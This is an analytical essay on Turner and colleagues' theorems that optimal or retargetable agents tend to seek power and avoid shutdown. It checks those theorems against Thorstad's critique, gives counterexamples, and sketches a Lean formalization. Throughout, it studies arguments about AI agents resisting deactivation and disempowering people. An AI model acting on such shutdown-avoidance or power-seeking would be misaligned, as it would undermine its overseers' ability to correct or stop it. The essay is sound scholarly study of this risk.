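The worst outcome is also a fruit in four of the six arrangements, so the anti-optimal agent survives in as many arrangements as the optimal one, though not the same ones. The tendency therefore does not depend on the agent being good at getting what its utility function rewards. An agent that picks the outcome with utility closest to 7 always takes the outcome worth 5 in this orbit, so it also survives in four of the six arrangements.

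At temperature $T=1$, the Boltzmann agent almost always chooses the outcome with utility 10. When death has this utility, it is more likely than survival only if $e^{10/T}>e^{5/T}+1$, that is, when $T$ is below about 10.4. At higher temperatures survival is more likely in all six arrangements, because the agent chooses almost at random and there are more fruits than deaths.

A natural-looking rule may fail to be EU-determined because of how it breaks ties. Suppose the agent picks the best outcome but chooses death whenever death ties for best. With utilities 1, 1 and 0, it dies in two of the three arrangements, so the relation fails even though the fruits contain two copies of death. A program that returns the first maximum in a list behaves this way if death is listed first. Theorem A.13 covers random tie-breaking but not rules that favour a particular outcome in a tie.

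### Quantilizers and distributions

For six of the seven rules, proposition A.11 is about probability distributions over utility functions. It compares the probabilities of choosing from $A$ and from $B$, averaged over $\mathbf{u}$. The result for quantilizers is only about single utility functions.

The difference arises because a probability can be averaged over $\mathbf{u}$ only if it is a measurable function of $\mathbf{u}$. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for the other six rules and conjecture it for quantilizers. A short argument proves the conjecture. A quantilizer's choice probabilities depend only on how $\mathbf{u}$ ranks the finitely many lotteries in $C$, including ties. There are finitely many such rankings, and the utility functions that produce a given ranking form a set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Each such set is measurable, and each choice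 probability is constant on it, so the choice probabilities are measurable functions of $\mathbf{u}$. The result therefore extends to distributions over utility functions, given the uniform base distribution that proposition A.11 assumes.

A second part of the conjecture concerns base distributions that are not uniform. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers, meant the base distribution to be adjustable, and the top fraction $q$ is then measured by base probability and not by the number of lotteries. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result still holds if no option in $A$ has a higher base probability than any option in $B$. As stated, this is false. Let $A$ be certain death and $B$ a certain cherry, with $q=0.1$ and the following options:

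| Option | Base probability |
|---|---|
| Death | 0.10 |
| Cherry | 0.10 |
| Death with probability 0.9, apple with 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cherry with probability 0.9, apple with 0.1 | 0.75 |

Swapping death and cherry maps the four options onto themselves, so $B$ contains one copy of $A$ and all the conditions hold. The utilities are again 10, 5 and 0. If death has utility 10, certain death is the best option and fills the whole top tenth. The same is true of the certain cherry if the cherry has utility 10. Each side therefore has two arrangements of the utilities.

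In the other two arrangements, the apple has utility 10 and the best option is a gamble worth 5.5. If death has utility 5, the best gamble has base probability 0.05 and fills only half of the top tenth, so certain death gets the other half. If the cherry has utility 5, the best gamble has base probability 0.75 and fills the whole top tenth, so the certain cherry gets none of it. Death is therefore favoured in three arrangements and the cherry in two. A corrected conjecture would also have to restrict the base probabilities of options outside $A$ and $B$.

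### What "retargetable" does not mean

In ordinary English, a system is retargetable if its user can give it a new goal. The formal definition does not require this. It only sets conditions on parameters that favour $A$, so if no parameter does, the conditions hold automatically for every $n$. An agent that always chooses $B$, whatever its parameter, is therefore $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$ for every $n$, while one that always chooses $A$ is not retargetable from $A$ to $B$ for any $n$. Turner and Tadepalli use the phrase "(trivially) retargetable" for an agent that picks one of five actions at random, four of which belong to $B$. The Boltzmann agent is also trivially retargetable for the Pac-Man utilities at temperatures above 10.4, since none of the six arrangements makes death more likely than survival.

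The definition also has a direction. If $f$ is retargetable both from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $A$, theorem 3.6 applies both ways, and each orbit must contain as many parameters that favour $A$ as parameters that favour $B$. The agent then has no tendency towards either set.

A single parameter can make retargetability fail. No permutation changes the utility function that is zero everywhere, so it forms an orbit of its own. If the agent favours $A$ under this parameter, no permutation can retarget it, and the "most" relation fails too. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the zero function when they discuss trained agents, which may stay where they are if they receive no reward.

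In definition 3.5 and theorem 3.6, $A$ and $B$ are only labels. Turner and Tadepalli note that they often interpret $A$ and $B$ as events with probabilities, but that their results require "no such structure". The function $f$ can be any real-valued function of two labels and a parameter. In the example with the numbers 1 to 6, let $A$ mean that a machine stays on and $B$ that it switches itself off. The machine then switches itself off for five of the six numbers, and by the theorem "most" parameters favour shutdown.

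Theorem 3.6 does not involve POWER, states, rewards or an environment. To connect it with power-seeking, one has to show separately that the outcomes in $B$ require the agent to gain power. Turner and Tadepalli say that a trained policy seeks power if its actions lead to states with high average optimal value, and that such states "generally" allow larger option sets.

The action that leads to the larger set can also be the one that leads to less POWER. In the four-state environment used earlier to separate POWER from optimality, with independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, action N (to $s_2$) leads to more POWER than action NE (directly to $s_3$, with $s_4$ one step further). Suppose an agent picks the final state with the highest reward and takes the shortest route there. Let $A$ contain the final state $s_2$, and let $B$ contain $s_3$ and $s_4$. Swapping $s_2$ with $s_3$ or $s_4$ gives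 two copies, so the agent is two-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$. It reaches the outcomes in $B$ by taking NE.

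## Where the plain-language claims go beyond the theorems

Most results in the two papers are stated in both symbols and English. Some of the English versions are exact, some leave out a condition, and some describe machines that the formal models do not include. The table compares six of the stronger English claims with the nearest formal result for each.

| Plain-language claim | Nearest formal result | What the claim adds |
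|---|---|---|
| Going right is optimal for most reward functions | In every orbit, right beats or ties with left in the vote | A majority over all actions together |
| In fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power | One action beats or ties with another if its options contain a copy of the other's | That every such environment has the required symmetry |
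| Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown | Policies that maximize long-run average reward tend not to stay for ever in any one given state | That shutdown is a single state and that rewards along the way do not matter |
| Highly intelligent agents tend to seek power | Results about exact maximization in a known, finite MDP | That intelligent agents behave like exact maximizers |
| Better training algorithms are more retargetable | None | The whole claim |
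| Sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power over the world | Theorem 3.6, for any function that meets definition 3.5 | That real training meets the definition, and that the favoured outcomes require power over people |

### "Most reward functions"

The claim in the first row is the caption of a figure in the 2021 paper. Proposition 6.9 compares right only with left, not with shutting down. Against all the alternatives, right can fall short of a majority. In the earlier example with uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, its probability of being optimal was 0.47. "More reward functions favour right than left" would be more accurate, although the two counts can be equal.

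The second row comes from the abstract of the 2022 paper, where Turner and Tadepalli summarize the earlier work without its main condition. Without that condition, the summary is too broad, because an agent that can only choose between two terminal states is in a fully observable environment, yet neither choice leaves it with more options. Turner and colleagues include the condition in the abstract of the earlier paper, where they state that certain symmetries of the environment are sufficient for the tendency.

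A reader with some training in analysis may take "most" to mean most by volume. If rewards are drawn uniformly from a cube, the distribution is exchangeable, so the orbit counts carry over to volumes. But the set of reward functions that give two states the same reward has volume zero, so a statement about volume doesn't constrain behaviour on them. People usually write reward functions of this kind, such as 1 for winning and 0 for everything else. The orbit relation does cover them, but many of the reward functions in their orbits can favour neither of the options being compared.

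Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a typical reward function over game screens would look like "random noise" to a human, so they also analyse reward functions with only four adjustable numbers, one for each kind of item in a game. The objectives a designer would consider are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the set of reward functions counted in the main theorems.

### "Seek power"

In their conclusion, Turner and colleagues refer to seeking power in two senses. The formal one is choosing actions that lead to more POWER, and the intuitive one is preserving options. The two can diverge, as in the earlier four-state environment with actions N and NE. They also diverge over time, because the agent keeps its options open only until it uses one of them. In the simplified Pac-Man game with independent uniform rewards, a player who can still choose between the cherry and the apple has POWER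 2/3 at $\gamma=1$. Once the player has eaten the cherry, the game is over and POWER is 1/2, the same as after death.

Most readers who worry about AI have a third sense in mind, which is power over people. The formal model contains one agent, and other people's actions are part of the fixed transition probabilities. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. They cite work on two-player games in which an agent behaves adversarially when its objective is to minimize a human's empowerment (a measure of how strongly someone's actions influence what they later observe). That result does not address the worry about power-seeking, which is that an agent with some other objective would cause people to lose control as a side effect.

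### "Intelligent agents"

Turner and colleagues call optimal policies a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents". An optimal policy is the best policy for a known reward function in an environment whose transition probabilities are all known. They concede that real agents rarely meet this standard, but they expect the main conclusions to generalize.

The 2022 results make intelligence look less important, since random and anti-optimal agents show the same tendency when the copy condition holds.

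### "Avoid shutdown"

The formal basis for this phrase is corollary 6.14. It applies when the agent can reach two different states and stay in either forever. For most reward distributions, the probability that some policy with the highest long-run average reward ends up staying in the first state is then no higher than the probability that some such policy ends up elsewhere.

This holds for every state of that kind, including pleasant ones. In figure 1 it applies to $r_{\nearrow}$ as much as to $\varnothing$. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that such robots tend not to stay on that spot, though they may well pass through it. Shutdown differs because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent can only avoid staying there permanently if it never enters.

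Long-run average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, and the conclusion can fail when the agent discounts at all. Suppose that from $\star$ the agent can either shut down at $\varnothing$ or go through a corridor $w$ to a terminal state $x$, where it survives. Consider the four reward functions that give $-1$ to one state and 0 to the others.

| State with reward −1 | Better choice for $0<\gamma<1$ | Better choice by long-run average |
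|---|---|---|
| $\star$ | tie | tie |
| $\varnothing$ | survive | survive |
| $w$ | shut down | tie |
| $x$ | shut down | shut down |

Under long-run average reward, the orbit splits one to one between survival and shutdown, as the corollary allows. With discounting, it splits two to one in favor of shutdown, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. Some other orbits, such as the one where one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, split two to one in favor of survival. The "most" relation therefore holds in neither direction. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the connection between average reward and discounting with $\gamma$ close to 1, and this example shows that the connection needs an extra condition.

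The claim about agents that would stop people from deactivating them also assumes that the model contains an action that prevents shutdown and that the agent can find it. If people can switch the agent off whatever it does, every policy faces the same risk of shutdown, and resisting cannot earn more reward.

### Splitting the shutdown state

A modeller can reverse the result by describing one outcome in more detail, as Pac-Man's many "game over" states showed. Suppose an agent chooses among four end states, all with different rewards, and one of them is shutdown. Shutdown is best in a quarter of every orbit and survival in three-quarters. Theorem A.13 guarantees this ratio because the other three end states are three copies of shutdown.

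Now suppose the model records the battery level at shutdown, and the agent can choose among five possible readings. Five of the eight end states are then shutdown states. If all eight rewards differ, a direct count shows that shutdown is best in five-eighths of every orbit. The theorem now favors shutdown, because the shutdown states contain a copy of the three survival states, but it guarantees only that shutdown is best at least as often as survival. Corollary 6.14 also remains true. Each of the five shutdown states is best in only an eighth of the orbit, so the agent tends to avoid each particular shutdown state even though it tends to choose shutdown.

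The result also depends on what selects the reading. If chance selects it with equal probabilities, shutting down is a single gamble over five states, and the agent shuts down only if their average reward exceeds the highest of the three survival rewards. With independent uniform rewards, the probabilities are as follows.

| Model of shutdown | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One end state | 25% |
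| Five end states, chosen by the agent | 62.5% |
| Five end states, chosen by chance | 15% |

Each of these models fits the definition of an MDP. A state may include details that do not affect what happens next, and nothing depends on the battery after a permanent shutdown.

One might reply that nobody's objective depends on the battery reading of a machine that is off. Take a reward function that gives 0 to all five shutdown states and 1, 2 and 3 to the others. Its orbit has $8!/5!=336$ elements. In 210 of them, a shutdown state gets the reward of 3. Only six elements give all five shutdown states the same reward, and all six favour survival. The orbit includes the other 330 because permutations can give different rewards to shutdown states that the original function rewarded equally. If the modeller admits only reward functions that ignore the battery, the admissible set is no longer closed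 under permutation, and the modeller has to apply the theorem again to the smaller set.

### Objectives over histories

The domain of the objective matters as much as the division into states. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, "off" and "on", and then makes two further binary choices. Its utility function assigns a number to each complete sequence of three actions. Four of the eight sequences begin with "off" and four begin with "on". If all the utilities differ, each first action is best in exactly half of the orbit. Exchanging "off" and "on" in the first position maps each set of four sequences onto the other, so the agent is retargetable in both directions and has no tendency to prefer either first action.

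If the utility function depends only on the final state of the world, and "off" freezes the world while "on" leads to four different results, then "on" is best in four-fifths of every orbit with distinct utilities. The asymmetry also returns if the histories stop when the machine does, because then only one history begins with "off", though the physical situation is the same in every case.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a case in which the tendency is reversed. At the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose every action except down kills the player. If the parameter assigns a distinct reward to each possible first action, one of the four fatal actions is best in four-fifths of the orbit. If the parameter assigns rewards to later outcomes instead, survival has the advantage, because a living player can reach more of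 them. Both results follow from the same theorem.

The retargetability paper states that an outcome can be a state, a trajectory or the receipt of an object. Its list of limitations describes retargetability over actions as less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice. This is a reasonable argument about the kind of system people want to build. Applying the theorem to a trained system still requires knowing which differences the system's goals can distinguish, and the theorem takes this as an input.

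### Montezuma's Revenge: what is proved

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to connect the abstract theorem with learning. The player explores a temple with many rooms and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards in the original game are rare, and many learning algorithms never leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether agents tend to leave that room, and some of their answers are better supported than others.

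The best-supported answer concerns an agent that maximizes the reward of the screen visible after 1,000 steps. Let $O_{\text{leave}}$ be the reachable final screens that require leaving the first room, and let $O_{\text{stay}}$ be the other reachable ones. Each screen gets its own reward. Appendix C shows that leaving beats staying by a factor of at least

$$n=\left\lfloor \frac{|O_{\text{leave}}|}{|O_{\text{stay}}|}\right\rfloor .$$

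The proof pairs each staying screen with a different leaving screen, then repeats this with unused leaving screens as many times as possible. Each complete pairing gives one copy. A player might leave the room, return, and end on a screen it could have reached without leaving. The proof allows for this by showing that the probability of leaving is at least the probability of ending in $O_{\text{leave}}$, and the probability of staying is at most the probability of ending in $O_{\text{stay}}$. The limited form of transitivity then gives the result.

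This claim is proved as stated, but the proof relies on a fact about the game that no one has derived. Turner and Tadepalli assume that 1,000 steps are enough to make the leaving screens more numerous. They argue that combinations of points, inventories and rooms make them far more numerous, but they do not compute $n$. The premise is plausible, and a formal proof would have to assume it or include a model of the game.

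### Four numbers instead of one per screen

A designer would not set a separate reward for every screen, so the appendix also considers a reward that depends only on the final inventory. This reward is a weighted sum of the items held, so a vector $\alpha$ of four coefficients determines the objective. Proposition C.9 states that leaving beats staying by a factor of at least three for all vectors in $\mathbb{R}^4$, but its proof ends with that result only for positive coefficients.

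The written proof relies on this restriction. One step adds the probability that the best single item is a sword, torch or amulet to the probability of ending empty-handed on a leaving screen, and bounds the sum by another probability. If the coefficients are $-2$ for keys, $-1$ for swords, $-3$ for torches and $-4$ for amulets, the sword is the best single item, so the first term is 1. Ending empty-handed is best overall, and most such screens lie outside the first room, so the second term is also close to 1. The sum is then close to 2, so the bound fails, because no probability exceeds 1. With positive coefficients the second term is zero and this problem does not arise. The proposition may still be true for negative coefficients, but the written proof does not establish it there.

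A much shorter argument covers positive coefficients. Elsewhere in the paper, Turner and Tadepalli suppose that an agent that explores three more rooms can finish with both a sword and a key. Finishing with only the key is then never optimal, because adding a sword increases the reward. A player who stays can finish only with the key or with nothing, so every positive $\alpha$ favours leaving. No orbit contains an element that favours staying, and the argument works without rearranging goals. The agent leaves because the reward function was designed to value every item.

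The same observation weakens the semi-formal argument that swapping the coefficients of key and sword would make a trained agent leave the first room. An agent that can collect both would leave under the original coefficients too. No positive $\alpha$ makes such an agent stay, so the definition of retargetability is satisfied vacuously, with no vectors that need retargeting. The swap has an effect only if the agent can finish with one item but not both.

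### From maximization to learning

The appendix contains one learning algorithm simple enough for a proof. It chooses repeatedly among five actions with fixed rewards. At each step, it takes the action with the highest estimated reward or, with probability $\epsilon$, explores one of the other four. A single trial is enough for it to learn an action's reward exactly. Turner and Tadepalli show that after $T$ trials the algorithm finds the best action with probability at least

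$$1-\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{4}\right)^{T}.$$

The paper sets $T=100$, treats this probability as approximately 1, and concludes that the algorithm is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other actions.

The approximation depends on $\epsilon$, which the proposition does not specify. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the bound is 0.92, and at $\epsilon=0.01$ it is only 0.22. The proposition fails for some permitted settings. Suppose the rewards are 1 to 5 in some order, the initial estimates are 1 for "down" and 0 for every other action, and $\epsilon=0.001$. With probability $0.999^{100}\approx 0.90$, the algorithm never explores and keeps choosing "down" whatever the order of the rewards. Requiring enough exploration and equal initial estimates would repair the result, but it would then cover only a learner that has almost certainly tried every action.

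For the full game, Turner and Tadepalli compare two algorithms. DQN, a deep learning method from 2015, does not explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of item coefficients can retarget it. Go-Explore, a later method that records promising places and returns to them, can probably find distant items, so they argue that it is more retargetable. They base this argument on what each algorithm can discover, and do not prove that the required permutations exist for Go-Explore.

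The paper also conjectures that if a sequence of decision functions converges to one with the tendency, then under "rather mild conditions" all functions far enough along the sequence have it. This would cover planning methods that approach an optimal policy step by step. Convergence for each parameter separately is not enough. Suppose an agent chooses between death, a cherry and an apple, which have three different utilities. At stage $t$, it picks the best outcome if the two highest utilities differ by more than $1/t$, and otherwise picks death. For any particular utilities, the agent eventually chooses optimally. But at every stage, some orbits have their two highest utilities closer than $1/t$, and the agent always picks death in those orbits. The conjecture does hold for a single orbit if the limit has no ties, because the orbit is finite.

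### "Better training algorithms are more retargetable"

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that changing the reward can redirect the trained agent from one outcome to another, because a training method is useful if it can produce agents for many different tasks.

The formal definition of retargetability differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, because an agent that never chooses $A$ satisfies the definition for every $n$. In the choice among five actions, a broken program that always jumps counts as more retargetable away from "down" than an optimal agent, which is only four-fold retargetable. Repairing the program makes it more useful but lowers its formal retargetability.

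The step to advanced AI is weaker still. Turner and Tadepalli introduce it as "some speculation". They suppose that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented inside it, that different reward functions would instil different goals, and that some of those goals would require power. If so, they write, advanced training will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. In their conclusion, they drop these conditions and write that the theory "suggests" sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power over the world. Elsewhere they say that their results do not prove this, that the results would be of no concern if the AI were aligned, and that they would not apply if the decision process were not retargetable.

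### Thorstad's restatement

Thorstad offers the most detailed philosophical criticism of the 2021 paper and restates its formal results in simpler notation, but some of the simplifications change the mathematics. He correctly describes the "most" relation in words as requiring that at least as many permutations make one state more powerful as make the other more powerful, but his formula appears to have a strict inequality between the two counts. With a strict inequality the relation could never hold, because if every state has the same reward, the orbit has one element and all states have equal POWER, so the condition would be $0>0$.

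He also writes about the agent's credences about its own rewards. In the original, the distribution can represent an observer's beliefs about an agent that knows its reward function and optimizes it. POWER assumes that the agent picks the best policy for each reward function, which an agent uncertain about its rewards could not do.

A footnote adds that the converse also fails at $\gamma=0$, a case the original excludes. At $\gamma=0$, the comparison between $\ell_{\swarrow}$ and $r_{\searrow}$ holds in both directions because each offers a choice of two next states, even though $r_{\searrow}$ has more options.

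The most consequential slip concerns shutdown. Thorstad infers from his version of proposition 6.9 that in figure 1, at any discount rate, going right is optimal for most reward functions when compared with going left, and so is going left when compared with shutting down. The proposition does not support the comparison with shutdown, because neither room contains a copy of the shutdown option. An agent that enters $\varnothing$ stays there from the first step, while an agent that enters a room has to move on.

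The claim is also false for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Among the eight reward functions that give $-1$ to one state and 0 to the others, one makes left optimal but not shutdown (the penalty is at $\varnothing$), and two make shutdown optimal but not left (the penalty is at $\ell_{\triangleleft}$ or $\ell_{\swarrow}$). Shutdown is even favored over going right, by seven functions to six, among the 28 that give $-1$ to two states. The shutdown result of Turner and colleagues avoids both problems by using long-run average reward and grouping all the alternatives together. The slip makes the theory look stronger than it is, so correcting it does not weaken Thorstad's case against the theory.

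### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue some values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He objects that the theorems concern a different premise, that agents will resist being switched off. An agent might keep itself running to save whales or help people. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could remove options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

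The theorems do not prove that an agent that preserves its options will also take resources at others' expense. Turner and colleagues label that step a conjecture. Defending it would require a model with several agents and limited resources, in which one agent's gain could reduce what the others can do.

Thorstad also objects that the same counting argument can favor harmless behavior. He replaces the shutdown state in figure 1 with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the agent can also stay in each of these states, three of them are enough to contain a copy of either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions compared with going left or right. One response is to accept this, in which case designers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. Another is to say that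 a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike. But then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states, either here or in the original argument.

The dilemma is a sound point about interpretation, and it does not refute the theorem. A defender can choose the second response and say which differences between states real training could teach an agent to care about. Differences between rooms, people and resources probably affect many tasks, while differences between idle internal states probably affect few. That is a plausible reason to count the first kind and ignore the second, but it comes from knowledge of training and has to be defended separately from the theorem.

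Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, $-100$, $-150$ and $-500$. In three-quarters of the rearrangements of these values, a crime is best. Adding more possible crimes would increase the share, yet it would hardly make him more likely to have become a criminal. He describes the relation as a count of involutions (permutations that are their own inverse), but the orbit uses all permutations, and involutions enter only through the copy condition. The difference can be large. For eight states, 30 per cent of the 764 involutions leave a unique highest reward where it is, compared with 12.5 per cent of all permutations.

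The objection still holds after this correction. By the earlier bound, if one arrangement can be at most $K$ times as probable as another, an $n$-fold result guarantees odds of at least $n/K$. In Thorstad's upbringing example, $K$ is enormous, and adding crimes to the list raises $n$ without making any of them likely. For an AI system, $K$ depends on how strongly training favours the arrangements its designers want. Turner and colleagues suspect that acceptable reward functions may be hard to find. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system with reasonable training data to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. The theorems support neither of these empirical expectations about $K$.

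### Rewards and trained goals

Even a complete account of which reward functions designers choose would not establish what goals trained agents have, because a reward function used in training need not become the agent's goal. This is the main reason for Turner's May 2023 note on his early post, and the 2022 paper had already raised it in a footnote. There, Turner and Tadepalli say that they use "reward function" loosely when they speak of a trained agent's goals, since reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will maximize reward in new situations.

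The criticism affects the two papers differently. The 2021 theorems assume a policy that is optimal for $R$, so they apply to a trained agent only if it maximizes some state-based reward function, whether or not that is the function its trainers used. In theorem 3.6, the function $f$ can be the entire training process, with the training reward as its parameter $\theta$, and no assumption is needed about what the trained agent maximizes. But applying the theorem requires showing that permuting the training reward changes the trained agent's behaviour as definition 3.5 specifies. For a large neural network, this would require knowing how it behaves after training on many permuted reward functions, most of which nobody would use in practice.

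## What it would take to verify the theorems in a proof assistant

Two general web searches and one search of preprints found no public machine-checked version of either paper. The searches did not directly cover GitHub, Lean's discussion forum or the Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle's collection of user-contributed proofs), so a little-known formalization may exist.

The closest work is on related topics. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean 4 proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from axioms about preferences between lotteries. The paper presents its formalization as a foundation for AI alignment and includes a structure called `safetyConstraint`, but the name doesn't affect what the kernel checks. A forum post, *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies*, proposes a different definition of POWER because its author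 thinks that parts of the 2021 formalization fit the intuitive concepts poorly. The new definition is meant to fit them better, but it requires harder mathematics.

### Proposition 3.4 in Lean

Proposition 3.4, the basic counting result of the 2022 paper, states that simple retargetability implies the "most" relation. In Lean 4, the definitions, statement and proof could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

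def SimplyRetargetable (G : Type*) {Θ : Type*} [Group G] [MulAction G Θ]
    (fA fB : Θ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ φ : G, ∀ θ : Θ, fB θ < fA θ → fA (φ • θ) < fB (φ • θ)

def MostAtLeast (G : Type*) {Θ : Type*} [Group G] [MulAction G Θ]
    (fB fA : Θ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ θ : Θ,
    Set.ncard {x ∈ MulAction.orbit G θ | fB x < fA x} ≤
      Set.ncard {x ∈ MulAction.orbit G θ | fA x < fB x}

theorem prop_3_4 {d : ℕ} {Θ : Type*} [MulAction (Equiv.Perm (Fin d)) Θ]
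    (fA fB : Θ → ℝ)
    (h : SimplyRetargetable (Equiv.Perm (Fin d)) fA fB) :
    MostAtLeast (Equiv.Perm (Fin d)) fB fA := by
  obtain ⟨φ, hφ⟩ := h
  intro θ
  have hfin : (MulAction.orbit (Equiv.Perm (Fin d)) θ).Finite :=
    Set.finite_range _
  refine Set.ncard_le_ncard_of_injOn (fun x => φ • x) ?_ ?_ ?_
  · rintro x ⟨⟨g, rfl⟩, hx⟩
    exact ⟨⟨φ * g, mul_smul φ g θ⟩, hφ _ hx⟩
  · exact (MulAction.injective φ).injOn
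  · exact hfin.subset (fun x hx => hx.1)
```

This is an uncompiled draft. Lemma names change between versions of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, so the proof may need small repairs.

The line `import Mathlib` loads the library. In both definitions, `G` is a group and `Θ` is the type of parameters. The entry `[MulAction G Θ]` supplies a rule for applying a group element to a parameter, written `φ • θ`. It also guarantees that the identity changes nothing and that applying two elements in turn gives the same result as applying their product. Turner and Tadepalli write a single function $f(X\mid\theta)$ with a label $X$. The draft, like their appendix, uses a separate function for each label, `fA` and `fB`.

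The line that starts with `∃ φ` is definition 3.3, which requires a permutation `φ` such that, for every parameter `θ` that favours $A$, the permuted parameter favours $B$. Swapping `∃ φ` and `∀ θ` would let the permutation depend on the parameter, and the proposition would then be false, as the orbit of $(1,0,0)$ showed earlier.

`MostAtLeast` is the "most" relation with $n=1$. The line `∀ θ : Θ` covers every orbit, because each parameter belongs to one. The braces to the left of `≤` select the parameters in the orbit that favour $A$, and those to the right select the ones that favour $B$. `Set.ncard` counts the elements of a set.

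In the theorem, `Fin d` is the set of numbers from 0 to $d-1$, and `Equiv.Perm (Fin d)` is the group of its $d!$ permutations. The next line introduces the two functions, and `h` is the hypothesis that they are retargetable. The conclusion follows the last colon, and the proof follows `by`.

The proof is the earlier counting lemma. `obtain` names the permutation, `intro` fixes an orbit, and `hfin` records that the orbit is finite. The `refine` line uses a Mathlib lemma that compares the sizes of two sets using a one-to-one map from one into the other. The three bullets show that `φ` sends every parameter that favours $A$ to one that favours $B$ in the same orbit, that `φ` is one-to-one on these parameters, and that the target set is finite.

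`Set.ncard` gives every infinite set the size 0. Every orbit here is finite, so the count is correct. If someone reused these definitions with an infinite group, infinitely many parameters that favour $A$ could be counted as none. `MostAtLeast` would then no longer mean "most", although Lean would still accept the definition.

### What each group of results needs

Mathlib contains more than 270,000 formalized theorems (Lean, 2026), so it already includes much of the mathematics that the power-seeking papers use. The papers differ greatly in how much of it they use, and the table ranks their results from least to most demanding.

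| Results | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit counting (3.4, 3.6) | Group actions, orbits, finite counting | Group actions, orbits, finite counting | Finite group theory in Mathematical Components |
| Expected-utility choice (A.11, A.13) | Permutation matrices, measures, integrals | Matrices, measures, integrals | Matrices and, in a separate library, measures |
| POWER and optimality at $\gamma<1$ (6.6, 6.9) | Geometric series in Mathlib, MDPs in separate projects | MDPs with rewards, policy values, optimal policies | Finite MDPs, Bellman operator |
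| Results at $\gamma=1$ (6.12 to 6.14) | Determinants, polynomials, limits | Determinants, polynomials, limits | Determinants, polynomials, limits |

The last row lists general mathematics. The published descriptions of the MDP libraries do not include the limits that Turner and colleagues need at $\gamma=1$.

### Orbit counting

Formalizing Theorem 3.6 requires little beyond the code above. The admissible set $\Theta$ may contain only part of an orbit, so it has to become a set inside a larger type on which the permutations act.

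In definition 3.5, the function $f$ is defined only for parameters in $\Theta$, but condition 1 evaluates it at $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ before condition 2 requires this parameter to be in $\Theta$. The order doesn't trouble a reader, but Lean would not accept the expression until someone reversed the conditions or extended $f$ to the larger type. Either change gives the same theorem. The rest of the proof adds up the sizes of $n$ disjoint finite sets.

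Formalizing both results would take an estimated 100 to 300 lines of Lean, or a day or two for an experienced user. The written proof of theorem 3.6 takes about half a page and uses only finite counting.

### Expected-utility choice

Theorem A.13, which is for single utility functions, needs finite sets of vectors, permutations of their entries and the fact that applying the same permutation to $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ preserves the product $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{u}$. It involves no probability distribution over utilities.

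The formal statement has to be more explicit than the printed one. Turner and Tadepalli let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be subsets of $\mathbb{R}^d$ and suppose that $p$ "returns a probability of selecting an element of $X$ from $C$". A Lean user would make the sets finite, place $A$ and $B$ inside $C$, and replace the quoted phrase with a precise hypothesis. The direct proof given earlier uses only one consequence of that phrase, that adding lotteries to $X$ never lowers $p(X\mid\mathbf{u})$.

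The direction of the permutations also needs care. The papers define $\phi\cdot R$ by $(\phi\cdot R)(\phi(s))=R(s)$, so its value at $s$ is $R(\phi^{-1}(s))$, which could be miswritten as $R(\phi(s))$. Mathlib's permutation matrix is the transpose of the papers' matrix, so using it unchanged would also reverse the direction. Every theorem about copies would survive either mistake, because these theorems use involutions, for which $\phi=\phi^{-1}$ and the matrix equals its transpose. A result that uses other permutations might not hold.

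Extending the theorem to distributions over utility functions requires measurability and integrals. The proof of lemma B.5 changes variables in an integral and multiplies by $|\det\mathbf{P}_\phi|$. This factor is unnecessary because the integral is over a pushforward distribution, and the determinant appears only in the change-of-variables formula for densities. The proof still holds because a permutation matrix has determinant 1 or $-1$, so the factor equals 1. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) cites a Mathlib formalization of the change-of-variables formula, but this lemma needs only the simpler rule for pushforwards.

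Formalizing theorem A.13 and the seven decision rules of proposition A.11 would take an estimated 500 to 1,500 lines. Most would go into setting up the action of permutations on distributions and proving that each rule is measurable.

### POWER and optimality below γ = 1

POWER brings in the environment. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose row for each state lists the probabilities of the next state. The visit distribution from $s$ is then the row for $s$ in

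$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\pi^t = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $P_\pi$ has non-negative entries that sum to 1. The maximum absolute row sum norm of $\gamma P_\pi$ is therefore $\gamma$, so the series converges for $0\leq\gamma<1$.

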